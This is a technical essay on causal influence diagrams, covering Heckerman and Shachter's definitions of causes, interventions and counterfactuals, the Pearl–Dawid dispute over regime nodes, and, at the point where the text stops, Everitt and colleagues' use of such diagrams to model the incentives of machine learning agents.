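An influence diagram of a bet on a fair coin needs no arc from the bet to winning if it leaves out the coin, because the probability of winning is 1/2 for either bet. Yet the bet is a cause of winning. The diagram is good enough for choosing a bet, since neither is better than the other. If the coin landed heads with probability 0.6, the probability of winning would be 0.6 for a bet on heads and 0.4 for a bet on tails, and the diagram would need the arc. Even with a fair coin, the diagram would need the arc if it included a node for the coin, because winning is then a function of the bet and the coin.

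The medical example can have an arc without a cause. Suppose half of the patients are compliers and half are always takers, and that 80% of the compliers and 40% of the always takers recover if they take the treatment. When the doctor recommends it, everybody takes it and 60% recover. When the doctor advises against it, only the always takers take it, and 40% of them recover. So

P(recovery | taken, recommended) = 0.6 and

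P(recovery | taken, advised against) = 0.4.

Unless the diagram has a node for the type of patient, recovery needs an arc from the recommendation as well as one from taking the treatment. The arc is needed even though the recommendation doesn't itself affect recovery, because a patient who takes the treatment against the recommendation must be an always taker, and always takers respond less well. Similarly, in the example of the sneezing visitor, knowing a common effect made its two causes dependent.

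Heckerman and Shachter find the same failure in a diagram with decisions about smoking and diet, where a gene affects both lung cancer and cardiovascular health. If the diagram omits the gene, it needs arcs from smoking and lung cancer to cardiovascular health, even though only the diet decision changes cardiovascular health.

### Causal influence diagrams

In their 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter call an influence diagram causal if every chance node is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by the node's parents. The diagram of the coin bet that omits the coin fails this test. Winning has no parents in that diagram but is responsive to the bet, so the diagram needs an arc from the bet to winning.

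They prove that these checks on individual nodes are enough to guarantee that X is unresponsive in states limited by Y whenever every directed path in the diagram from the decisions to X passes through a member of Y. If there is no directed path from the decisions to X, X is simply unresponsive. Shachter and Heckerman later used these path conditions to define a causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues use the same name for a different kind of diagram, in which the arcs into decisions are causal too.

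A causal influence diagram cannot omit an effect of a decision, but it can still contain superfluous arcs, such as the one from the recommendation to recovery. A node's parents are certain to be its causes only if every arc is needed for the probabilities and each parent that is a chance node has a decision that can set it directly.

### Direct and atomic interventions

Judea Pearl treats setting a variable directly as a basic idea. Heckerman and Shachter object that one cannot recognise such an action without already knowing some causes. Suppose that, to find out whether wealth makes people happy, someone gives a person a large sum of money and tells them it is stolen. If the person does not care where the money came from, the gift affects their happiness only by changing their wealth. Most people would care, so learning that the money was stolen would also affect their happiness.

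They therefore define interventions in terms of unresponsiveness. A set of decisions I is a direct intervention on a set of variables X if

- every variable in X is responsive to I, and
- every chance variable is unresponsive to I in states limited by X.

The doctor's recommendation is a direct intervention on taking the treatment. A small payment to patients who take it would probably be one too. A large payment might not be, because patients could spend the money on better health care and recover for that reason.

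An atomic intervention on x is a decision that intervenes directly on x alone. The options are to set x to any of its values or to stay idle, which leaves x as it would otherwise have been. Secretly injecting a patient with a drug would qualify if the drug has no placebo effect, but physically forcing the patient to take it may not, because the force itself could make the patient worse. Heckerman gives the example of disabling a car's battery. Draining the battery fluid affects the rest of the car only through the battery, whereas blowing up the car also empties the fuel tank.

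### Mapping variables

Each value of a mapping variable is a function. In the medical example, the type of patient is a mapping variable, because "complier" stands for a function from the doctor's advice to what the patient does. Another mapping variable relates taking the treatment to recovery, and its four values are "helped", "hurt", "always cured" and "never cured".

An always taker takes the treatment whatever the recommendation, so we can't learn from either recommendation whether the treatment helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. The mapping variable is well defined only if the problem includes an atomic intervention, possibly an imaginary one, that could stop an always taker from taking the treatment.

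An equivalent definition of cause uses mapping variables. C is a cause of x if C is a minimal set for which the mapping variable from C to x is unresponsive to the decisions. In Heckerman's paraphrase, "the way C affects x is not affected by" the decisions.

A mapping variable contains more information than the probability table it replaces. Suppose that smoking is harmful, unlike in the gene story, and that a person's risk of lung cancer is 0.15 if they smoke and 0.01 if they do not. The person needs only these two numbers to choose, because they can weigh the added risk of 0.14 against the pleasure of smoking. But the mapping variable from smoking to cancer has four values, and the two risks do not determine all of their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the person would get cancer only if they did not smoke.

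| When the person gets cancer | Probability | If p = 0 | If p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not they smoke | 0.01 − p | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only if they smoke | 0.14 + p | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Only if they do not smoke | p | 0 | 0.01 |
| Never | 0.85 − p | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Suppose the person smokes and gets cancer. The probability that they would have avoided cancer by not smoking is (0.14 + p) / 0.15, which ranges from about 0.933 to 1. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. They show that without confounding it is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 0.15 / 0.01 = 15. If smoking never prevents cancer, p is zero and the probability equals this lower bound of about 0.933.

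More data on the two risks would not narrow the range. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that even in a randomised experiment, every value between the bounds is compatible with the observed distribution, unless the data include further variables. The range is narrow here only because the effect is large. If the risk for non-smokers were 0.10, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.333 to 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts hearing lawsuits over harmful exposures have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half if there is no confounding.

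The mapping variable can also matter before the person chooses. A clairvoyant cannot say in advance whether someone will get cancer, but could reveal the value of the mapping variable, because it is unresponsive to the decision. Suppose smoking adds 5 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100. Without further information, smoking has an expected utility of 5 − 15 = −10 and not smoking has −1, so the person should not smoke. If they knew the mapping variable's value, they would smoke unless they would get cancer only if they smoked. Their expected utility would be 0.86 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.3 if p = 0, and 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 if p = 0.01. The information is therefore worth 4.3 in the first case and 5.25 in the second, although the risks of cancer with and without smoking are the same in both.

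No clairvoyant is available, but Heckerman and Shachter imagine a test that measures how susceptible a person's lung tissue is to cancer from tobacco smoke. Such a test could be worth no more than the value of knowing the mapping variable.

### Canonical form and counterfactuals

An influence diagram is in canonical form if every responsive chance node is a descendant of a decision, and every chance node that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty is then in nodes that the decisions cannot affect. Canonical form generalises one that Ronald Howard devised for calculating the value of information.

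To put a diagram into canonical form, one begins with the unresponsive variables. For each responsive variable, one then finds a cause, adds the mapping variable from that cause, and makes the responsive variable a function of the two. Finally, one works out how the unresponsive variables depend on one another. In the medical example, taking the treatment becomes a function of the recommendation and the type of patient, and recovery becomes a function of taking the treatment and the mapping variable from treatment to recovery. The two mapping variables may be dependent, and if a gene explains the dependence, it has an arc to each of them. In the coin bet, the coin already serves as a mapping variable, because how it lands determines which bet would win.

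Heckerman and Shachter accept that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions. They want canonical form mainly for counterfactual questions about what would have happened under a different choice, given what actually happened. For example, if the doctor recommended the treatment and the patient took it and recovered, would the patient have recovered had the doctor advised against it?

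To answer a counterfactual question, one copies the decisions and every responsive variable. The original nodes represent what happened, and the copies what would have happened. The unresponsive variables are the same whatever the doctor does, so they need no copies and link the two halves of the diagram. One then enters the facts in the original half and the alternative recommendation in the copy, and calculates the probability of recovery in the copy as in any Bayesian network.

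The earlier figures illustrate the calculation. Of 100 patients, 50 are compliers and 50 are always takers. Suppose the treatment helps 25 of the compliers, 15 would recover with or without it, and 10 would not recover either way. If the doctor recommends the treatment to everyone, 40 compliers and 20 always takers recover. If the doctor had advised against it, only 15 of those compliers would have recovered, but so would all 20 of those always takers, because they would have taken the treatment regardless. The answer is therefore 35 / 60, or about 0.58.

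An ordinary diagram can give the probability of recovery after advice against the treatment, 35 / 100 = 0.35. It cannot give 0.58, because it does not represent what a patient's actual recovery shows about how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Heckerman and Shachter add that the method can help with real decisions. For example, a healthy person who has not smoked for a year might want to know their risk if they start now. The same calculation gives that risk if the way smoking affects them stays the same from year to year.

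### Whether causes should depend on the available options

It seems odd that a gene would become a cause of recovery when someone invents a therapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a standard complaint that theories defining causes by what people can manipulate tie causation too closely to human abilities. The moon's gravity, for example, causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. Pearl (2018) holds in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that causal relations exist independently of any intervention. On this view, sex is a cause because variables such as height and hormone levels respond to it.

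Imaginary decisions answer part of the complaint, since anyone can imagine moving the moon. But whether one thing causes another may then depend on which decision one imagines, and Heckerman and Shachter argue that this is an advantage. They consider the claim that gender causes breast cancer, and imagine altering gender either by microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception or by a sex-change operation at birth. Someone could reasonably believe that the microsurgery would change whether a person gets breast cancer, and only by changing gender, while the operation would make no difference. For someone who believes this, gender is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not with respect to the operation. The claim that gender causes breast cancer is therefore incomplete until one says how gender is changed.

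One could object that the word "gender" is too vague, because the microsurgery changes a person's chromosomes and the operation does not. Using separate variables for chromosomes and anatomy would remove much of the apparent conflict. Heckerman and Shachter themselves ask for variables defined clearly enough that a clairvoyant could state their values. Their example may therefore show only that it helps to name the decision when a variable is vague.

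Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of body weight on mortality is ill defined, because losing weight through diet and losing it through exercise can have different effects. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this reasoning would rule out states such as obesity, high blood pressure and male gender as causes, although epidemiologists have successfully treated them as causes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* takes a position between the two, accepting that sex and race can be causes but holding that numerical claims about their effects need more care.

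Pearl answers that the effect of obesity refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that changes a person's weight and lets everything else respond as it normally would. This is close to an imaginary atomic intervention in Heckerman and Shachter's sense. In their terms, a diet that also affects mortality other than through weight is not a direct intervention on weight, so it does not show what weight itself does. The two sides could agree on this and still disagree about whether a causal claim is complete if it does not mention a particular intervention.

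A more serious problem is that the definition can count too many things as causes when there are few decisions. Suppose a person's ashtray is always full if they smoke and always empty if they don't. The full ashtray is then a cause of lung cancer with respect to the decision to smoke, because changing the act always changes the ashtray, which makes cancer trivially unresponsive in states limited by the ashtray. Heckerman and Shachter notice a mild form of this problem in the coin bet, where matching the coin and winning are causes of each other.

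Any uncertainty in the link between smoking and a full ashtray removes the false cause. If a guest might fill the ashtray, there are states in which it is full whether or not the person smokes, and in some of them smoking still determines whether the person gets cancer. Adding a decision to empty the ashtray has the same effect, because the ashtray could then be empty whether or not the person smokes. If every variable has its own atomic intervention, real or imaginary, and there are no other decisions, canonical form reduces to Pearl's structural equations.

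But we cannot always give every variable its own intervention. Heckerman and Shachter describe an insulated cylinder of gas with a movable top. If the top can move freely, placing weights on it sets the pressure and the volume changes as a result, so pressure is a cause of volume with respect to the weights. Fixing the top in position sets the volume and the pressure changes as a result, so volume is a cause of pressure with respect to fixing the top. Nobody can do both at once, so adding more decisions could not settle which of the two is the cause. This is the strongest case for naming the decision in a causal claim, because the answer depends on the available options even though neither variable is vague.

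## Decisions as interventions on a causal network

Heckerman and Shachter define causes in terms of decisions. Judea Pearl instead starts with a network whose arcs are already causal and treats a decision as an intervention on it. Philip Dawid also uses interventions, but he represents them with extra nodes and gives the other arcs no causal meaning of their own. Pearl's and Dawid's methods usually lead to the same choice, although they differ in which parts of a diagram they treat as causal.

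### Causal arcs before any decision

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes the arcs of a causal graph as showing "who listens to whom". A variable "listens" to its direct causes, so in the gene story, the arc from gene to smoking means that people's genes directly affect whether they smoke. Pearl suggests that readers who distrust the metaphor ask instead what the direct sources of variation in smoking are, or whether smoking is a function f(gene, u) whose value really depends on the gene, where u stands for everything else about the person that matters.

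None of these tests refers to a choice, so they also cover causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's position, which affects the tides. The expression do(x) still has a meaning when x is a position of the moon, but using it does not imply that anybody could move the moon.

In the standard causal reading, which *Causal Inference* (2025) sets out, an arc means there may be a direct effect, and a missing arc means there is none. This reading also rules out arc reversal. If arcs represent relevance, gene → cancer can be reversed to cancer → gene without changing the beliefs the diagram represents, but on Pearl's reading the reversed arc would mean that cancer alters a person's genes.

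### The gene story when smoking becomes a decision

If someone makes a person in the gene story smoke, that person's smoking no longer depends on the gene. The graph for do(smokes) therefore omits every arc into smoking and keeps every arc out of it. An appendix to *Augur* (2025), a paper on time series, describes the operation as severing the influence of the variable's natural parents. Removing the arcs into smoking from the graph corresponds to removing the factor P(smoking | gene).

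Pearl's approach treats a person's own decision the same way. To choose, the person compares do(smokes) with do(does not smoke). The graph for each intervention has no arc from the gene to smoking. The risk of cancer is 0.11 in both cases, so it gives this person no reason to abstain.

Suppose the person takes a genetic test before deciding whether to smoke. The influence diagram then needs an arc from gene to smoking. This arc looks the same as the one the intervention deleted, but it is an information arc and means that the person knows their genotype when they decide.

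| Situation | Arc from gene to smoking | What determines the probability of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Present, because the gene affects the habit | The gene: 0.8 for carriers, 0.2 for others |
| A person decides without a test | Absent | The option chosen |
| A person decides after a test | Present, because the person knows the genotype | Any policy the person adopts |

Unlike the deleted arc, the information arc has no fixed probabilities attached. Suppose everybody takes the test, and people smoke if they do not carry the gene and abstain if they do. Smokers then have a cancer risk of 0.02 and non-smokers a risk of 0.2. Smokers now get cancer a tenth as often as non-smokers, whereas in the original population they got it almost three times as often. Smoking is harmless in both cases, and the overall risk is still 0.11.

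### Policies that use an observation

Let z be something the decision maker observes before choosing x, and suppose that x does not affect z. If the decision maker follows the policy π, the probability of the outcome y is

P(y | π) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) π(x | z) P(z),

where the sum runs over all values of x and z. The observation occurs with its usual probability P(z), the policy then gives the probability of each choice, and each choice acts as an intervention on someone for whom z is true. If z is the gene, the formula amounts to replacing the factor P(smoking | gene) in the network's product with π(smoking | gene). A plain do(x) is the special case in which the policy picks x whatever the observation. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, use the term "dynamic regime" for an intervention whose value depends on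 earlier variables.

The difference matters when the effect of x depends on z. In a modified gene story, smoking raises a carrier's risk from 0.1 to 0.4, while everyone else's risk is 0.02 whether or not they smoke. Half of the population still carries the gene.

| Policy | Proportion who smoke | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody smokes | 1 | 0.21 |
| Nobody smokes | 0 | 0.06 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.135 |
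| Smoke only without the gene | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Smoke only with the gene | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Half of the people smoke under each of the last three policies, but the risk of cancer ranges from 0.06 to 0.21. P(cancer | do(smokes)) and P(cancer | do(does not smoke)) alone are not enough to calculate these risks, because they average over carriers and non-carriers. If people enjoy smoking, the best policy is for only non-carriers to smoke, because half the population then gets the pleasure and the risk is the same as if nobody smoked.

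The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x, z) is not a safe substitute for P(y | do(x), z). The two agree when z is the gene itself, but not when z is an imperfect test. Suppose that in the original story, where smoking is harmless, a test gives the right answer for 90% of carriers and 90% of non-carriers. Among people with a positive result, 90% carry the gene, so their risk is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182 whether or not they choose to smoke. In the undisturbed population, however, the risk among people with a positive result is 0.195 for smokers and 0.145 for non-smokers, because their smoking habits are further evidence about the gene. Someone who used those figures to decide whether to smoke would wrongly conclude that smoking raises the risk.

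The formula is valid only if x does not affect z, because it uses P(z), which is the same for every choice. If z were a cough caused by smoking, its probability would depend on whether the person chose to smoke. In Heckerman and Shachter's terms, z must be unresponsive to the decision, which is also the condition for observing z before deciding.

### Regime nodes

A causal network and an ordinary Bayesian network can look identical on paper, and only a note in the text tells the reader which is meant. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, puts the difference into the graph. A variable that someone might set gets an extra parent called a regime node. If T is a treatment with two options, its regime node F has three settings:

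- F = 1: somebody gives the patient the treatment.
- F = 0: somebody withholds it.
- F = ∅, or "idle": nobody intervenes, and T takes whatever value it would naturally take.

Each setting of F selects a different probability distribution for the other variables, as a parameter does in a statistical model. F is not itself a random variable, so it has no probability of being idle. Data usually come from the idle setting, but a decision maker wants to compare F = 1 with F = 0. The data can help with that comparison only if some feature of the distribution stays the same across settings.

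Dawid expresses what stays the same as conditional independence. In ordinary probability, A is independent of B given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the distribution of A. Extended conditional independence allows B and C to include regime nodes. A must consist of random variables, since a regime node has no distribution that could change. The statement

Y ⊥ F | T

then means that the distribution of the outcome Y for a given treatment is the same whether the treatment arose naturally or somebody imposed it. This is Dawid's definition of "no confounding". When it holds, one can read the effect of the treatment straight from observational data.

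It fails in the gene story. With a regime node for smoking, the graph is F → smoking ← gene → cancer. Two arrowheads meet at smoking, so the trail from F to cancer is open when smoking is known. Among smokers, the risk is 0.164 if F is idle and 0.11 if somebody made them smoke. When smoking is not known, the trail is closed, so cancer is independent of F, and the risk for the whole population is 0.11 in all three settings. Ordinary d-separation gives both results without a separate rule for deleting arcs.

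Dawid uses the graphs F → T → Y and F → T ← Y to show what the regime node F adds. Without F, T → Y and T ← Y are equivalent, because neither implies any independence. Adding F distinguishes them. F → T → Y implies Y ⊥ F | T, which allows T to affect Y. F → T ← Y implies Y ⊥ F, so setting T makes no difference to Y.

Shachter's fuel gauge illustrates the difference. Suppose the tank is full half of the time, and the needle is right with probability 0.9 whether the tank is full or not. If nobody touches the needle and it points to "full", the tank is full with probability 0.9. The two graphs give the same probabilities for this and everything else one could learn by watching, but different predictions about what happens when someone moves the needle.

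| Graph | P(tank full) after pushing the needle to "full" | P(tank full) after pushing the needle to "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| F → needle → tank | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| F → needle ← tank | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Which variables get a regime node

In Dawid's approach, the graph's entire causal content is the set of independences that one can read from it, and the direction of an arc has no further causal meaning. Dawid gives the example of an instrumental variable Z, which is associated with an exposure X but is related to the outcome only through X. The graph has an arc from Z to X and a regime node for X. One cannot infer from this that Z affects X, because the graph is equally consistent with a common cause of both.

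The same is true of the arc from gene to cancer in the gene story. If only smoking has a regime node, reversing this arc gives F → smoking ← gene ← cancer, which implies the same independences as the original graph. Dawid's diagram therefore does not show whether the gene causes cancer or cancer causes the gene, and a person deciding whether to smoke does not need to know. If the gene also had a regime node, the two graphs would not be equivalent, because arrowheads from that node and from cancer would meet at the gene in only one of them. For Pearl, the arc from gene to cancer is a claim about the effect of changing the gene, even if nobody is considering such a change.

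Dawid therefore has a reason to be sparing with regime nodes. Each one adds assumptions about what an intervention would do, and nobody can judge whether those assumptions are true without knowing what the intervention is. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) responds to Ilya Shpitser's comments on the theory by calling it "only natural" to introduce regime nodes only for genuine real-world interventions. Dawid would still accept an artificial node as a tool if it made a calculation easier.

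Shpitser had shown that such tools are never necessary for working out an effect with the rules known as the do-calculus, which turn expressions containing do(x) into ones that observational data can supply. Regime nodes for the interventions in the question are enough. Dawid's example has an exposure A that affects an outcome Y only through an intermediate variable M, while a hidden variable H affects both A and Y. A might be smoking, M tar in the lungs and Y cancer. If only A has a regime node, one can still derive

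P(y | F = a) = Σ P(m | a) Σ P(y | a′, m) P(a′),

where the outer sum runs over the values of M and the inner sum over the values a′ of A, and all the probabilities on the right come from the idle setting. The usual explanation of this "front-door formula" treats the inner sum as the effect of setting M. Dawid proves the result by algebra alone, so nobody has to imagine an intervention that puts tar into people's lungs without cigarettes.

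### Intentions and interventions

A regime node represents a modeller's assumptions but does not justify them. To argue for them, Dawid distinguishes the treatment a person would receive if nobody intervened, T*, from the treatment the person actually receives, T. Dawid calls T* the "intention to treat". T equals T* when F is idle and otherwise equals the value F imposes.

The arcs that ran into T in the observational graph run into T* instead, and T keeps only its outgoing arcs from that graph. A new arc from T* to T represents the normal case, in which T takes its intended value, and this arc disappears when F imposes a value. This construction explains why Pearl deletes arcs. In the gene story, the gene still affects a person's inclination to smoke after an intervention, but the inclination no longer determines whether the person smokes.

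The cancer risk is 0.164 for someone inclined to smoke and 0.056 for someone who is not, whether somebody makes them smoke or abstain. Comparing smokers with non-smokers in the population means comparing people with different inclinations. A person who notices a craving can treat it as the observation z in the policy formula. The craving makes it more likely that they have the gene, but resisting it would not lower their risk.

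Dawid's argument for the simple condition Y ⊥ F | T requires the intended treatment T* to be "ignorable", meaning that once somebody has imposed a treatment, T* gives no further information about the outcome. Ignorability fails in the gene story. We cannot test it with observational data, because when F is idle everyone who is inclined to smoke does so. The most convincing reason to accept it is random assignment, since a coin toss has no connection with anyone's genes. Dawid uses T* to justify a graph, then removes T* and keeps F, T and the other variables.

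This analysis covers only interventions that set a variable to a fixed value, regardless of anything learned beforehand. In an influence diagram, these are decisions without information arcs. Dawid notes that policies which respond to earlier observations need a further extension.

### Pearl and Dawid in 2022

Pearl concedes in his commentary that Dawid's framework can do everything the do-calculus can, once a regime node correctly imitates do(x). But he considers the regime nodes redundant, because a modeller needs causal knowledge to attach them correctly.

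Pearl's example has an exposure, an outcome and a hidden common cause, with an arc between every pair, so the graph asserts no independence. If all three arcs are reversed, the new graph cannot be distinguished from the original using data on the three variables. But when a regime node F is added for the exposure, the original graph implies that the hidden cause is independent of F, whereas the reversed graph implies instead that the outcome is independent of F. The independences among the three variables cannot determine which graph is right, so the arcs must have contained causal information before F was added. If they already contained it, Pearl asks, why clutter the graph with F? He used regime nodes in the early 1990s but soon gave them up for this reason.

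Pearl also argues that arcs are closer than independence statements to how people store causal knowledge. We know that roosters do not cause the sunrise, and can check at a glance whether a graph is consistent with that. Pearl says he cannot be sure that four of Dawid's independence statements have no missing symbols, even after 37 years of working with the notation.

Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replies that Pearl has misunderstood his procedure. The modeller starts with a graph that already contains regime nodes, rather than adding them to an observational graph, and so never has to choose between T → Y and T ← Y without F. Pearl's starting graph is not observational either, because it requires each variable's probabilities given its parents to stay the same however the parents got their values, and that condition compares regimes. Dawid concludes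 that Pearl's graph is an augmented graph, with a regime node for every variable, but that Pearl leaves these nodes implicit.

In Dawid's view, drawing interventions in the graph exposes assumptions that might otherwise go unexamined, simplifies the rules of the do-calculus, and lets the modeller leave out interventions that make no sense. Pearl had complained that Dawid's assumptions need checking for every decision variable in the graph. Dawid agrees, but answers that the same assumptions need checking in Pearl's graph.

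If every variable has a regime node, this part of the dispute is about notation, since Dawid accepts that Pearl's graph and the fully augmented graph mean the same thing. The disagreement is substantive when only some variables have regime nodes, because Pearl's graph then implies things that Dawid's does not, such as what would follow from changing the gene.

Pearl's three-variable example proves that observed independences are not enough to predict interventions, which Dawid had never denied. It does not prove that causal knowledge must first take the form of arcs. A driver can judge directly that pushing the fuel gauge's needle would not fill the tank. Perhaps that judgment depends on a more basic idea of how gauges work, as Pearl believes, but he supports this view mostly with introspection and everyday language.

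The two agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both hold that data from an undisturbed system are not enough to determine what an intervention would do, so someone has to supply causal assumptions from knowledge of the subject. Both start from a graph that describes probabilities under both observation and intervention, and they calculate the same effects from the same assumptions.

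They also disagree less about the moon and the tides than it might seem. Dawid does not insist that causation always involves an agent, and would welcome a better account of causes that nobody can manipulate. But Dawid thinks "listening" will remain an "obscure metaphor" unless Pearl develops it further. Dawid suggests looking instead for relationships that stay the same across many contexts. For example, a medical test may have the same error rates in every hospital, and Newton's laws apply to the moon and the tides as well as to a falling apple. The settings of a regime node could then represent hospitals or other contexts instead of interventions.

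### Structural equations and canonical form

Pearl's other objection is that regime nodes cannot answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a smoker who got cancer would have avoided it by not smoking. Pearl arranges causal questions on a "ladder" with three rungs, association, intervention and counterfactuals, and regime nodes reach only the second. He lists several areas of research that depend on the third, including personalised decisions and much of the analysis of how effects pass through intermediate variables.

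Pearl answers counterfactual questions with structural equations, which extend the function y = f(x, u) to a complete model. Each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and an error term u, and all the uncertainty is in the error terms. To find what would have happened under a different x, one changes x and keeps the error terms the same. This is very close to Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form, where the mapping variables serve as the error terms. Canonical form, however, requires functions only for variables that the decisions can affect, and it includes a test of whether the mapping variables are unresponsive to those decisions. Pearl's models have a function for every variable in the network, and some later models of artificial agents include one for the decision as well.

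Dawid objects that many structural models fit the same probabilities. Let Y be the logarithm of the time a headache lasts. Suppose Y has a normal distribution with variance σ², and that aspirin changes its mean from μ₀ to μ₁. A structural model would be

Y = μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin, and Y = μ₀ + E₀ without it,

where E₁ and E₀ are error terms with mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ. The effect on one person is the difference between the two values of Y. Its average is μ₁ − μ₀ and its variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ². An experiment can reveal the means and σ², but it can never reveal ρ, because nobody both takes and does not take aspirin for the same headache.

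Suppose σ = 1 and aspirin lowers the mean by 1. If ρ = 1, aspirin shortens every headache by the same proportion. If ρ = 0, it prolongs about 24% of headaches. Someone who cares only about how long the headache is likely to last should make the same decision about taking aspirin in both cases, but the answer to "did the aspirin help me?" may differ. Dawid calls conclusions that data can support "sheep" and conclusions that depend on something like ρ "goats", and warns that a fully specified structural model makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

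In his reply to Pearl, Dawid also questions two assumptions that structural models make without argument. One is that the error terms, and only they, stay the same between what happened and what would have happened. The other is that an intervention only replaces one equation with a constant. Heckerman and Shachter's framework at least states these as explicit conditions, which a person can accept or reject. A mapping variable must be unresponsive, and an atomic intervention must have no side effects. The difficulty with ρ remains, because two people who treat ρ as a personal belief may calculate different answers to the same counterfactual question from the same data.

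### Richardson and Robins's reformulation

Richardson and Robins approach the dispute from the potential-outcome tradition, in which Y(t) is the outcome a person would have under treatment t. Their single-world intervention graphs split each variable that someone sets into two halves. One half is random, represents the value the variable would naturally take, and keeps the incoming arcs. The other is fixed at the imposed value and keeps the outgoing arcs. In the gene story, the arc from gene ends at the person's natural smoking habit, while arcs to any effects of smoking would start from the imposed value. The graph therefore shows both what causes the inclination to smoke and where an intervention breaks the link between that inclination and actual smoking.

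They show that Dawid's theory is essentially equivalent to theirs if one keeps the intention T* and drops the applied treatment T, the reverse of what Dawid does. They prefer this because T is completely determined by T* and F, and d-separation can miss some independences in graphs with such deterministic relationships.

They also argue that Dawid's final graphs, without T*, cannot distinguish a real effect from a coincidence. In their example, a manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol, though a hidden factor may explain the difference. The manufacturer hires a company to run a trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company tells participants what they are taking and alters the measuring software until the trial matches the earlier study. Cholesterol readings for a given treatment are then the same in both regimes, so Y ⊥ F |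 T holds, as it would for an honest trial without confounding. The problem is visible when T* is in the graph, because people who would have chosen the supplement anyway still differ from the rest.

Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answers that the settings of F refer to carefully described interventions. If F = 1 means "take the supplement and have your cholesterol measured with the altered software", the graph correctly predicts the reading, though that would be an odd prediction to want. If F = 1 means only "take the supplement", the trial did not carry out that intervention. This answer defends the formal theory but also shows how much depends on the description of F. Two graphs can look identical and satisfy the same independences even though one describes taking a supplement and the other describes taking it and tampering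 with the measurement. Heckerman and Shachter's test for a direct intervention would exclude the altered software, since it changes the reading other than through the supplement.

Dawid accepts other criticisms from Richardson and Robins, who corrected one of the conditions in the 2021 journal version of the theory and found a gap in a proof that treated regime nodes as independent of one another. Dawid fills the gap by assuming that the setting of one regime node does not restrict the settings available for another. This assumption can fail, for instance when a second stage of surgery is possible only after a particular first stage, but Richardson and Robins show that a weaker condition is enough.

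The remaining disagreement is mostly about potential outcomes. Dawid regards them as unnecessary for predicting the effects of interventions but says they "seem unavoidable" for counterfactual questions. He and Pearl therefore both accept that regime nodes alone cannot answer counterfactual questions, but they differ on how far to trust the models that can.

Regime nodes are also useful to people who do not share Dawid's reasons for them. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) starts with a causal graph, as Pearl would, then adds regime nodes to express causal claims as conditional independences. For example, it defines A as having no direct effect on B if B is separated from A's regime node when all the other variables are held fixed by intervention.

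## Arcs into decisions as causes of behaviour: diagrams of artificial agents

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help somebody choose well. Everitt and colleagues draw them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective. Their diagrams are for an outside observer, such as the system's designer, who can sensibly ask what causes a decision. In Heckerman and Shachter's theory, the decision maker's own choices have no causes, so the theory excludes that question.

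*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) relates this use of the diagrams to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physical workings and predicting it from the goals it seems to pursue. An influence diagram suits the second kind of prediction. The practical attraction, according to *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues), is that one can predict some behaviour without fully understanding the system's internals.

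### A model with a missing function

Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram as an influence diagram in which every arc reflects the causal structure of the environment. This includes arcs between chance nodes that no decision can affect, which Heckerman and Shachter's condition does not constrain. A structural causal influence model adds structural equations like Pearl's for the chance and value nodes, with mutually independent error terms.

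The decision node has an error term but no function. The agent supplies one by adopting a policy,

d = π(parents of D, error term of D),

where the error term allows the agent to randomise. Adding π to the other functions produces an ordinary structural causal model of Pearl's kind. The decision now has causes in the same sense as any other variable, and one can ask what it would have been if something earlier had been different. Everitt and colleagues credit Dawid with an informal version of this model in 2002. Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form would not be enough, because it supports counterfactual questions only about variables downstream of a decision.

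Suppose the agent's policy in the umbrella problem is to take the umbrella only after a wet forecast. If someone broadcasts a false wet forecast on a dry day, the agent will carry the umbrella, so the forecast is a cause of the decision. If the policy is always to take the umbrella, the false broadcast doesn't change the decision, although the diagram has the same arc. An information arc therefore shows that the observed variable can cause the decision, and the policy determines whether it does.

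*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses causal influence diagrams in this sense. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) also let the variables upstream of a decision limit the available options. In one of their examples, a consumer with bank balance b and income y can spend any amount c with 0 ≤ c ≤ b + y. A consumer who always spends 80 if possible must spend less when b + y falls to 50. Here the balance affects the decision even if the consumer's plan doesn't depend on it.

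### Which observations an optimal policy uses

Everitt and colleagues' first example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The diagram contains the path

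race → high school → education → grade → accuracy,

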